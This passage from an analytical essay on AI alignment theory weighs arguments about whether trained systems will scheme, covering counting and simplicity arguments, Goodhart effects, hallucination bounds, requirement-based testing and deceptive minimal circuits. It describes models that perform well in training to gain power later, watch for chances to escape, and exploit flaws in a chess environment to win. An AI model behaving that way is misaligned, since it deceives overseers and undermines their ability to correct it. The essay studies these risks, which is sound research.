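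Even if Pope is right about culture, his explanation allows for a similar leap in AI. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, by continuing to learn and building on earlier results. AI systems that learned continuously and shared what they found might do something comparable. Pope accepts that AI could improve very quickly if it contributed to AI research or gathered its own training data. He considers the second riskier, because a system that repeatedly chose its own data might drift from human values. But he expects change to be less abrupt than in human history, with more opportunity for experiments along the way.

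Some readers have since suggested that language models that reason at length before answering come closer to Pope's conditions, because they do much of their problem-solving within a single chain of reasoning. But developers can train a model on the content of its reasoning, whereas what an animal learns cannot be written into its genes through natural selection. The model also keeps its representation of human values from one problem to the next, instead of starting from nothing as a newborn does.

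Pope expects present alignment methods to survive most improvements in ability. He lists eight methods and eleven recent technical advances, and predicts that no advance would make any of the methods useless. This is a forecast, though he points out that researchers could test the 88 pairs of method and advance. Most of the advances he lists make training more efficient or more stable, so they are a weak guide to what would happen if a system began to pursue aims in unfamiliar fields, which is the case that concerns Soares.

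Pope's reply seriously weakens the inference from evolution to AI, but it does little to weaken Soares's claim about competence and aims. Without the analogy, though, no historical example supports that claim. Soares says the failure happens "by default", and thinks humanity could master the problem as it has mastered other scientific fields. If he is right, dangerous behaviour is likely under current methods but not unavoidable, because it depends on what developers do.

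### Original science and scheming

A commenter on Soares's essay asked why a system should learn to pursue goals coherently, for instance by avoiding shutdown, before or at the same time as it learns to do excellent science. He pointed out that matter and energy are equivalent at a deep level, but people learned to harness huge amounts of energy without being able to make huge amounts of matter. Likewise, a system might learn two abilities at very different times even if they share a logical structure.

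Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 that the ability to do original science and the ability to scheme arrive together. He thinks general intelligence is nearly all-or-nothing, like a computer's ability to run any possible program given enough memory. A mind with general intelligence can form new concepts in any area and use them to make plans. Original science requires this, because nobody can supply the concepts of a field that does not yet exist. But a mind that can do this for mathematics can also do it for the people who supervise it, so it has what it needs to invent deception and strategy. Ruthenis concludes that a safe specialist in mathematics or engineering is impossible, because any specialist capable of original work will also be capable of scheming.

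The premise that general intelligence is all-or-nothing is doubtful. One reader replied that computers that can run any program have existed for decades, and researchers have combined them with planning methods in many ways without producing a general intelligence. Another reader cited evidence that mathematicians have more autistic traits on average than other people, and took this as a sign that someone can be good at mathematics without being equally good at deceiving others. Ruthenis could answer that such differences reflect practice and interest, and that a good enough mathematician could learn to deceive if it mattered enough. That answer is plausible, but it turns his claim into one about what a mind could learn in principle, and developers may care more about what a given system can do now.

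Even if Ruthenis is right that a generally intelligent system would be able to scheme, it wouldn't necessarily do so. A chemist who can make medicines can usually work out how to make poisons, but hardly any chemists poison people. Ruthenis says that general intelligence can serve any objective, so whether a system schemes must depend partly on its objective. His case therefore also depends on his argument that a general reasoner will examine the impulses it acquired in training and may discard some of them. People do this when they overcome a phobia through therapy, or when detached reflection on moral theory leads a kind person to endorse a killing. The outcome of such reflection is hard to predict, so a system that behaved well beforehand may not do so afterwards.

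But an unpredictable process may also end well. A system that cared about people might reflect on its impulses and come to care about people more consistently. Ruthenis doesn't consider alignment impossible, and he leans towards giving humanity a better than even chance of survival. His argument supports a limited version of inseparability, in which developers cannot remove the *ability* to scheme while keeping the ability to do original science. It doesn't show that a system with this scientific ability must scheme.

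In *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, a Springer Nature Research Communities summary of his 2025 journal article, Serge Dolgikh argues that a generally intelligent system must be able to explore, adapt and develop goals on its own. In his view, these abilities may lead it to views and behaviour that diverge from human norms, and developers cannot remove them without giving up general intelligence. He infers that alignment methods based on strict control may ultimately fail, and recommends watching for early signs of divergence and preparing for long-term coexistence with such systems.

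Within two sentences of his summary, Dolgikh goes from claiming that divergence can happen to claiming that it will. He first writes that exploration "may inherently lead" to divergence, then calls the divergence "a logical consequence" of open-ended intelligence. The first claim supports only the conclusion that divergence is possible. A related preprint, *The General Constraining Arguments of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), is more cautious. It argues that, under certain assumptions, generally intelligent systems will at some stage be able to form their own intentions and objectives, and that a runaway system "cannot be excluded".

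The argument also depends on whether a system explores new aims or only new ways to achieve the aims it has. A chess program can try out positions that no person has ever seen without changing what counts as winning, and much of science seems to need only this kind of exploration. Dolgikh includes the development of goals in his description of general intelligence, which builds part of the conclusion into the definition. Even a system that does revise its aims might keep human norms, as many people keep the values they grew up with after thinking hard about them. If his premises hold, nobody can guarantee perfect alignment, which is close to the reading on which some error always remains.

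### From an unavoidable gap to harm

Other researchers argue from the limits of learning instead of the nature of intelligence. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reject what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that really does optimise its specified objective. They compare four functions. Let *L* be a function's average loss (its penalty for mistakes) in the situations it will meet after training, so that lower is better:

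- *f\** is the best function of any kind.
- *f₁* is the best function that the chosen network can represent.
- *f₂* is the function in that network that scores best on the training data.
- *f₃* is the function that training actually produces.

The total gap between the result and the ideal is then the sum of three parts:

*L(f₃) − L(f\*) = [L(f₃) − L(f₂)] + [L(f₂) − L(f₁)] + [L(f₁) − L(f\*)]*

The first bracket is the optimisation error, which arises because training stops before it finds the best fit. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the training data is a limited sample of the world. The third is the approximation error, which arises because a finite network cannot represent every function. If the losses of *f\**, *f₁*, *f₂* and *f₃* are 0.05, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.17, the optimisation error is 0.03, the estimation error is 0.06 and the approximation error is 0.03, so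 the total gap is 0.12.

Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, but the optimisation error as they define it can be. The function that fits the training data best may also fit chance patterns in it, and developers often stop training early to avoid this. If early stopping gave *f₃* a loss of 0.12, the optimisation error would be −0.02 and the total gap would fall to 0.07. Their conclusion still largely holds, because no function can do better than *f\** and realistic training on a complicated task has almost no chance of matching it exactly.

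However, a gap in average loss does not always affect a system's behaviour. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 99% on every question and always choose the most probable answer. Its loss would be above zero because it is never completely certain, but it would make no mistakes. A system can therefore fall short of the mathematical ideal on simple tasks and still behave exactly as intended, though some mistakes will almost certainly remain on complicated tasks.

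A second gap would remain even if training worked perfectly, because the specified objective is only a proxy for what the developers want. Human preferences are vague, vary with the situation and are often inconsistent, so nobody can fully express them as a mathematical function. Developers can train another model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the objective, but that model is also imperfectly trained. In an example from Maier and colleagues, language models told to beat a chess engine often exploited flaws in the chess environment when they could not win by legal play.

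Whether such a gap matters depends on what happens when training strongly optimises the proxy. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Maier and colleagues rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which examine the difference between the proxy and the true goal. The effect of further optimisation depends largely on how common extreme values are in the tails of the distributions. Optimisation remains useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme differences, but it may become useless or even harmful if extreme differences are more common.

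Selecting harder on an imperfect measure can make the result worse. Suppose that 10,000 candidates have abilities spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that an exam measures ability perfectly except that clerical errors add 100 points to the scores of ten random candidates. The 100 highest scorers are those ten and the 90 ablest of the rest, so their average ability is about 9.5. The ten highest scorers are the ten with clerical errors, so their average ability is about 5, no better than that of the whole group.

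In this example, the harm is limited to losing the benefit of selection. The true goal can fall without limit only if a very high score can come with a disastrous result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that this can happen under some mathematical assumptions, but which assumptions fit a real AI system is an empirical question. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can determine this in advance, because the true goal has no exact mathematical form. They still call the harmful case a plausible default, arguing that the proxy leaves many things people care about unconstrained. That is a reason for concern, but ignorance about the tails does not by itself make the bad case more likely than the good one.

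A gap leads to a loss of human control only if several further conditions hold. The gap must affect behaviour that matters to people, and training must continue past the point where the proxy and the goal diverge. The system must also be an agent with aims that give it a reason to resist correction, and be capable enough to succeed. Maier and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. They propose limiting optimisation by stopping training early or restricting the model's size, which implies that the danger is avoidable. The well-established theory in the argument supports only the claim that some error always remains.

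### False statements as a proved case

A much more specific result concerns hallucinations, the falsehoods that language models state. In 2023, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that calibrated language models, whose probabilities match how often things occur in the data, must hallucinate at some minimum rate even if their training data contains no falsehoods. In 2025, Kalai, Vempala, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang extended the analysis to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know".

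The 2025 proof links a model's ability to write true statements to its ability to recognise them. Anyone can use a language model as a crude detector of falsehoods by accepting statements it gives a high probability and rejecting the rest. If no detector can reliably separate true statements from plausible false ones, this one can't either, so the model must give some false statements substantial probability. Apart from small corrections, the model's rate of false statements is at least twice the detector's error rate on an equal mixture of true and false statements.

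Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. Someone who has never read a person's birthday can only guess it. Suppose that a model's training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and that 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears exactly once. A statement removed at random then has a 20% chance of being the only one that gives that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns someone whose birthday the model has never seen. The model may remember every birthday that appeared once, but the number of those birthdays can still be used to estimate how many others the data has missed.

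If the model states birthdays for unseen people as often as its training text does, it will guess correctly about once in 365 attempts. It will therefore be wrong in about 20% of all its birthday statements. The theorem states this as a lower bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

*error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ*

Here *s* is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, *N* is the number of training statements, and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With *s* = 0.2, *E* = 364 and *N* = 100 million, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model would then be wrong at least 18% of the time. The bound is not useful for small datasets, because with 1,000 statements the third term alone is greater than 1.

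Training on text prediction tends to keep *δ* small, since a model whose probabilities were consistently too high or too low could improve its score by adjusting them. The bound therefore applies naturally to base models, which have had only this first stage of training. It applies less strongly to the assistants developers make from them, because later training can change how often a model answers.

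Kalai and his colleagues describe this way of avoiding the bound. A program that looks up questions in a reliable database and otherwise answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. It avoids the bound because it declines far more often than the people who wrote the training text, which makes *δ* large. A useful assistant could similarly decline when it was unsure, but it would need a way to tell when it was unsure, and the theorem does not guarantee that it has one.

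Kalai and his colleagues argue that common tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t/(1 − t)* points for each mistake. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points. A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, whereas one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. A model therefore scores best on average by declining to answer when its confidence is below the threshold, but how well models trained with such scores would recognise their own uncertainty remains an empirical question.

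Within its assumptions, the theorem gives the clearest support for the reading that some error always remains. It also illustrates how true and false statements can share a source, because a base model learns what statements of birthdays look like and produces false ones by the same process as true ones. But the two can still be separated, because a model can decline to answer. A developer can therefore reduce the falsehoods and keep the true statements, except for some that would have been lucky guesses. The theorem also does not show that danger is unavoidable, since the same bound covers a harmless wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose that could kill.

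## The objection that the safeguards require a complexity penalty

Most of what developers want from a system follows a pattern, and a learner that finds the pattern can handle cases that nobody tested. The free-safeguards argument assumes that a generally intelligent system will find this pattern. But for every solution that behaves as intended, others behave the same way on all the training data but differently elsewhere. One objection to the argument is that only a preference for simplicity rules out these other solutions. If so, the safeguards depend on a complexity penalty in the learning process, and intelligence alone does not provide them.

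### Why the training data is not enough

Suppose a system must answer 1,010 yes/no questions and its training data determines the answers to 1,000 of them. Each of the other ten answers can be yes or no, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them gives all ten intended answers. If training were equally likely to produce any of the 1,024, the system would get five of the ten right on average, as it would by tossing a coin. Its chance of getting eight or more right would be 56 in 1,024, or about 5.5%.

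More training data of the same kind would not help. If the data answered a million yes-or-no questions and left ten open, 1,024 functions would still fit the data. A learner with no inductive bias therefore learns nothing about untested cases, however well it does on the tested ones.

This gives a reason to doubt the premise that hostile or bizarre behaviour needs a source of its own. A system could learn any of the 1,023 unintended functions without bad examples or faulty rewards, since each fits the data as well as the intended one does. A defender of the premise could reply that a generally intelligent system has, by definition, learned reusable principles instead of separate answers. But a training process that reliably produces such a system must already have an inductive bias towards principles over separate answers. The definition also doesn't specify which principles the system has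 learned.

### Weighting programs by their length

One way to make a preference for simplicity exact is to use description length, the number of bits needed to write a program down. A program of *L* bits receives a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, the probability of writing it by tossing a coin for every bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. As long as no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1 and can be treated as probabilities. After we discard every program that contradicts the training data, the weights of the remaining programs give the odds between them.

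Suppose one program behaves as intended and a second adds an exception to it. The exception might need 10 bits for the "except when" construct, 20 to describe the trigger and 15 to describe what to do instead. The second program is then 45 bits longer, so its odds relative to the first are 2⁻⁴⁵, or about 3 in 100 trillion.

There are a great many possible exceptions, so one might worry that together they outweigh the plain program. Suppose that the construct always costs 10 bits, that the code weights of all possible triggers add up to at most 1, and that those of all possible replacements do too. If the plain program has *L* bits, the combined weight of every program that adds one exception to it is

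*2⁻ᴸ × 2⁻¹⁰ × (sum of trigger weights) × (sum of replacement weights) ≤ 2⁻ᴸ/1,024*

All the exceptions together therefore weigh at most 1/1,024 as much as the plain program. Allowing programs to stack several exceptions raises the limit only to 1/1,023. Some triggers may have very short descriptions, perhaps because the program already contains a detector for them, but the limit still holds because the weights of all the triggers add up to at most 1.

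The result depends on the programming language. If the construct took only one bit, programs with a single exception could have half as much weight as the plain program. The penalty also applies equally to wanted and unwanted exceptions. Developers may want a delivery robot to keep moving except when someone has collapsed in front of it. If no such case occurs in training, the penalty counts against this exception as much as against a harmful one.

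The complexity penalty removes added exceptions, but it may select wrong goals, because a program with a wrong goal can be shorter than one with the intended goal. If "run to the right" takes 5 bits fewer than "fetch the coin", it receives 2⁵ = 32 times the weight. If these are the only two candidates, the intended goal has a probability of 1 in 33. Training on more levels with the coin at the end doesn't change this probability, because both programs do equally well on those levels.

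A 5-bit handicap is small, though, and data on which the two goals differ can soon outweigh it. If the training signal is always right, one level with the coin elsewhere rules out the shorter program. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time, each level that favours the intended goal multiplies its odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Two such levels turn odds of 32 to 1 against the intended goal into 81 to 32 in its favour. This may help explain why Langosco and colleagues could redirect their CoinRun agent by moving the coin in only 2% of levels, although their training method did not weigh programs in this way. The calculation applies only to description length. A penalty on circuit size or running time can rank the same programs differently.

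### A guarantee about averages

Short programs have a further attraction, which is that one can prove something about their errors on new examples. Suppose that training finds a program of *L* bits that fits *m* independent examples without a mistake. The Occam bound states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

*error rate ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m*

where the error rate is the share of new examples from the same source that the program gets wrong.

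The proof limits the chance that a bad program fits the data by luck. A program whose true error rate is above ε fits all *m* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The proof adds up these chances over all candidate programs. The chance for each program of *L* bits is capped at δ × 2⁻ᴸ, which keeps the total within δ because the weights 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ × 2⁻ᴸ and solving for ε gives the formula.

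With a program of 1 million bits, 100 million examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is 693,152 divided by 100 million, or about 0.7%. Nearly all of the numerator comes from the program's length, so a program twice as long would have a bound of about 1.4%. If the program makes some mistakes in training, a weaker version of the result adds √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)) to its training error, or about 5.9 percentage points with the same numbers.

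For large neural networks, the simple version of the bound is often useless. A network with eight billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes 128 billion bits to write down. Unless someone found a much shorter description of the network, the bound would give no guarantee with fewer than about 89 billion examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) observe in *Alignment via Generalization* that the available complexity measures often give bounds too loose to explain how well modern networks generalise.

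Even a tight bound limits only the average error rate. A rate of 0.7% could consist of trivial errors spread over all situations, or of one disastrous exception that applies in about one situation in 150. An exception triggered once in a billion examples would barely change the error rate, so the bound does not exclude it. But such an exception makes the program longer, and the lower weight of longer programs counts against it.

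The bound also fails under distribution shift, because it assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. If no situation becomes more than *k* times as common after training, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of *k*. With *k* = 100, a bound of 0.7% becomes one of about 69%. The bound places no limit on the error rate in situations that had no chance of occurring in training, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle.

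It is also doubtful that the proof depends on simplicity. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), argues that the proof works because there are few short programs, and that any other small set of candidates would do as well. He imagines numbering all possible rules and considering only those whose numbers have the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. For m = 5, this number already has 2,185 digits, so most of these rules are enormously long. With 1,000 examples, there are only 168 such rules. The chance that even one with a true error rate of 1% or more would fit every example is at most 168 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.7%.

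Daniel Herrmann made a similar point in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses in a class and, he argued, works just as well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply to him in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025). According to Shalizi, they consider his algorithms ill-defined. Shalizi thinks the algorithms are well defined but depend on how one represents the hypotheses, as ordinary Occam algorithms do.

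The objection is too strong if it means that only simplicity can justify trust in untested cases. The average guarantee requires a set of weights chosen before the learner sees the data, and those weights could favour complicated programs. In practice, a learner restricted to 168 arbitrary rules would almost never find one that fitted the data, so the guarantee would be useless to it. Favouring short programs helps only if the patterns in the world have short descriptions in the chosen language. Other weights might also fail to penalise added exceptions, and the free-safeguards argument depends on that penalty.

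### The dispute over counting

Pope and Belrose reject the counting arguments based on the large number of unintended solutions. The dispute has centred on scheming, which Carlsmith (2023) defines in *Scheming AIs* as performing well in training in order to gain power later.

Carlsmith observes that a very wide variety of final goals could lead a system to scheme, if performing well in training is an effective way to gain power. A system whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems could both have this reason to perform well. The goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific. In a strict version of the argument, schemers are therefore more likely, other things being equal. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there are so many ways to end up with a schemer that the possibility deserves substantial weight. He puts the probability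 of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system that has coherent goals, understands its own situation and was trained by ordinary methods.

Belrose and Pope (2024) respond with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that only fits its training data can do almost anything on other inputs. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that fail on new data. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions fit the training data. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the other problems right, but trained networks do generalise to them.

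Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. The resulting networks had almost perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%. Training must therefore strongly favour some of the solutions that fit over others.

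Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule's results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Someone draws a random chord across a circle that contains an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if its two endpoints are random, 1/2 if it crosses a random radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the circle. Each method gives equal probability to a different set of possibilities, and nothing in the question favours one method over the others. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously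 is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the parody counts the wrong things. He accepts that counting functions is never sound, but thinks one can count the programs that compute them. The earlier example of 1,010 questions illustrates the difference. Suppose every program is a string of 2,000 bits, and any bits it doesn't use can take any value. If the intended answers follow a rule that takes 100 bits to write, the other 1,900 bits are free, so 2¹⁹⁰⁰ strings compute it. A program that stores the 1,000 training answers one by one has at most 1,000 bits left over, so at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings work that way. Programs that use the rule therefore outnumber those that store the answers by a factor of at least 2⁹⁰⁰, so if we count programs, we should expect a learner to generalise.

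Counting strings of a fixed length gives the same odds as weighting programs by their description length, because a program 5 bits shorter leaves 5 more bits free and so corresponds to 32 times as many strings. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay therefore described the counting argument and the simplicity argument as two forms of the same argument. The corrected argument no longer implies that networks fail on new data, but it now depends on the assumption that neural networks favour short programs. Belrose replied that this assumption is substantive, and saw no reason to expect conclusions about idealised programs to hold for networks. Hubinger agreed that the idealised model is wrong about networks in many ways, and said he had used it only to expose an error in the parody. He would be happy to count settings of a network's parameters instead, but doesn't think researchers understand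 them well enough.

Carlsmith gave a different reply, using an imaginary man called Bob. Bob's city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, so someone who doesn't know his tastes should think he quite likely ate at a Chinese restaurant. Suppose they then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has many more cinemas than golf courses. This shows that he doesn't choose leisure activities at random, but it reveals little about where he eats. Similarly, the success of networks on new data shows that training favours some kinds of network over others, but not whether it favours schemers.

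I think this reply can be strengthened, because a competent schemer would also get the new addition problems right.

The same commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that a system with almost any goal could give the right answers in training if doing so served that goal. High accuracy on problems like those in training is therefore good evidence against memorisation but much weaker evidence against scheming.

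Carlsmith gives little extra weight to the idea that schemers are simpler. Both schemers and non-schemers need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer's simpler goal saves bits only in the part of the system that selects which concept to pursue. A schemer also has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking for chances to escape. He guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal. He also warns that comparing the numbers of goals can mislead people who neglect how strongly training selects among them.

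*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* prompted a similar exchange. One commenter argued that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any space of possible goals, unless one built very specific information into that space. The reply compared this with genomes. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the genomes that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produced legs easily because it selected for them. In that exchange, the essay's author still accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they depart from how developers actually train systems.

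Both sides therefore accept that training needs an inductive bias and has one, so the objection is right that generalisation depends on something besides the data. They disagree about whether that bias favours intended goals, and counting the policies that fit the data cannot settle this without evidence about real networks. The CoinRun results give some support to each side. Training produced a wrong goal when the data left the choice open, but a few levels with the coin moved were enough to correct it, even though astronomically many stranger policies would also have fitted those levels.

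### Testing on requirements held out of training

Developers can also test the trained system, and if the test is good enough, the system's complexity doesn't matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua develop this idea in a framework they call Aligned-PAC learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard approach to proving how well a learner will do on new examples. Ordinary PAC learning uses one measure of loss and one source of examples, while Aligned-PAC learning uses a large collection of requirements, each with its own measure of loss, source of situations and threshold for acceptable loss.

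The main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Suppose model A predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than model B but handles hazards much worse. Because hazards are rare, model A may still have the better average score. If avoiding collisions in hazardous situations is a separate requirement, model A fails it, and no improvement on wide roads can compensate.

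Developers train the system on some requirements and then test it on others. If the system's average loss on a requirement is *r* and the threshold is τ, its score on that requirement is (*r* − τ)² when *r* is above τ and zero otherwise. The misalignment gap is the average score over the whole population of requirements minus the average over those used in training. A large gap means the system meets the other requirements less well than its training results suggest. A small gap is reassuring only if the training score is also low.

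The first theorem gives the size of a test that estimates this gap to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, when all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. Rounding both numbers up, the test needs

*N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² requirements and k = 1/ε examples of each*

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements with ten examples each. The developers also draw 3,506 times from the training requirements, allowing repeats, and collect ten fresh examples each time. The total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. Each of the two averages can then be wrong by up to 0.05, half to cover chance in which requirements the developers draw and half to cover the distortion from judging each requirement on only ten examples.

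These formulas do not include the length of the program. The Occam bound includes it because training chooses a program after seeing the data, so the proof must allow for every program that might have fitted by luck. Here the developers fix the system before drawing the test, so only that system could pass by luck. If they used the test to choose among all programs of 1 million bits, the same reasoning would require about 555 million fresh requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that anyone who uses the results to modify or select a system needs further independent tests, or an analysis that allows for the selection.

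A margin of 0.1 is also looser than it appears, because the scores are squares, so a system that exceeded every threshold by 0.3 would have an average score of only 0.09. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples, although the number of examples grows more slowly with a more elaborate estimator in the paper.

Developers who only want to know whether serious violations are rare can use a test that needs fewer examples. They accept a system only if it passes every requirement in the sample. With 600 sampled requirements and 35 examples of each, or 21,000 examples in total, a system that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 1% of all requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. The test may reject good systems, since one that exactly meets a threshold can fail by chance.

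Such tests are better at finding wrong goals than at finding rare exceptions. A requirement that places the coin in the middle of the level would expose the CoinRun agent's wrong goal at once. But if an exception has a trigger that occurs in one example in a million, the 35,060 examples from fresh requirements have only about a 3.4% chance of including it. A complexity penalty counts against the exception however rare its trigger is, but it doesn't help against a wrong goal that has a shorter description than the intended one.

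These guarantees all assume that developers draw the requirements independently from a distribution of their choosing, and the guarantees hold only for that distribution. If nobody thinks of moving the coin, the CoinRun agent can pass every test. A long list of requirements may be mostly near-duplicates. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but recognise that it might share blind spots with the system under test. Choosing requirements that faithfully represent what people want remains an open problem.

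The framework also does not explain how to produce a system that will pass. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, under strong assumptions, several trained models can be combined into a system that meets every training requirement. They leave open when learning from a limited number of requirements leads to success on the rest, which they say will depend on assumptions about the possible solutions, the requirements and the learning algorithm. Developers can therefore check a system without assuming that training favours simplicity, but they still need some inductive bias to obtain a system with a good chance of passing.

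## Whether the simplest or smallest program is free of unintended goals

A complexity penalty counts against added exceptions. Shah and colleagues imagined a system that behaves well only to avoid being shut down, and that system needs no exceptions. But it has to work out that good behaviour serves its aim, and this reasoning takes up space and time. One might therefore hope that the smallest program for a task would leave the reasoning out.

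The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned this hope in *Open question* (2018). Suppose developers search for a program that has predicted well in the past and use it to predict the future. They might get an agent that predicts well only because it has realised that the search discards poor predictors. When conditions change, it could start making predictions that serve its own aims. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be such an agent. A circuit here is a network of gates that each perform one simple logical operation on bits, and its size is the number of gates.

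### Deleting the reason to cooperate

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a prediction task would be free of unintended goals. If an agent reasons about whether it should predict well and always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning. Suppose a circuit has 1 million gates, of which 950,000 work out the prediction and 50,000 decide whether to give it honestly. Replacing those 50,000 with a fixed "yes" leaves about 950,000 gates and keeps the predictions the same wherever the agent would have cooperated. The original circuit was therefore not the smallest, and the new one can't decide to predict badly.

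In practice, the agent's reasoning could be mixed in with the prediction, or even scrambled by cryptography, in which case no efficient procedure could turn the larger circuit into the smaller one. A reader correctly replied that the smaller circuit only has to exist, even if no one can find it. But a proof would then have to show that the circuit exists without giving an efficient way to build it, which rules out most of the obvious proof strategies. Christiano also had no definition of an agent precise enough to state a theorem.

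Readers soon suggested counterexamples. One considered the smallest circuit that takes a description of any program and reports the first steps of running it. If that program simulates a person, the circuit's computation will contain someone with aims. Another reader proposed training a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. To predict well, the circuit may have to reproduce the opponent's reasoning and therefore contain an adversary. An opponent who knew about the training could choose moves so that the best replies were ones it could beat later, in which case the circuit's users would win the training games but lose the later ones.

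In both examples, the agent is in the circuit because the problem contained an agent. Christiano expected that a theorem would need to exclude such problems.

An example from evolution is harder to dismiss. The smallest circuit that spreads its genes well would probably pursue food and allies directly, rather than work out from first principles why they help, and would keep pursuing them in places where they no longer helped. Christiano accepted this point and said that his argument plausibly covers only agents that do a task as a means to some other end. He considered agents that pursue a useful proxy much more likely, but also much easier to deal with. The CoinRun agent is closer to the proxy case, because running to the right involves no reasoning about whether to cooperate that could be deleted.

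### A task that forces the smallest circuit to learn

In September 2019, Evan Hubinger argued that even the narrower claim fails if the smallest circuit for some task has to do its own learning. He describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state and the reward for each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it can expect. He makes two assumptions:

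- There is a natural set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with an average value of at least *B* works by learning. It searches for a good policy for the task in front of it, then runs that policy. One such task might be to classify an image using a set of labelled images supplied with it.
- For at least one task in the set, the search finds a deceptive policy. Hubinger uses the word broadly, for a policy that generalises in a harmful way.

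He then combines the *n* tasks into one. Each round of the combined task starts by picking one of the original tasks at random, with equal probability, and then follows that task's rules. If a circuit's values on the original tasks are *V₁* to *Vₙ*, its value on the combined task is

*V = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ)/n*

A circuit therefore reaches *B* on the combined task exactly when it averages *B* on the original tasks. The same circuit is the smallest that meets either requirement, and by assumption it is the circuit that learns. The combined task sometimes presents the case in which this circuit finds a deceptive policy, so the smallest circuit for a single task is deceptive.

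The requirement concerns an average, so it may not exclude a circuit that fails badly on one task. With 100 tasks and *B* = 0.99, a circuit that scores 1 on 99 tasks and 0 on the other passes.

The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, there is also a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. As one reader observed, the proof would work just as well for any property other than deception, and it doesn't require the circuit to search. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but said that the details about search explain why his assumptions might be true.

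A circuit could avoid learning by storing a policy for every task. Hubinger answered that the store grows with the number of tasks while a learning algorithm stays roughly the same size, so the learning algorithm is eventually smaller. A critic replied that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the direct solution, which would be faster if they had it. On this view, the pressure that removes reasoning about deception should also remove the search and leave only its result. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve, and said he would be surprised if stepwise descent were not the fastest method. The critic conceded that no table could cover infinitely many curves, but still expected a combination of good rules of thumb to beat a general search.

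The assumption that the search finds a deceptive policy relies on the fact that a small circuit has to search with little computation, but the policies it finds don't have to be small or fast. If it searches for short programs that fit the data, and some of those programs are deceptive, its own small size doesn't prevent it from finding one of them. Hubinger leaves open whether some other training objective would make a circuit apply the same safe standard to its own search.

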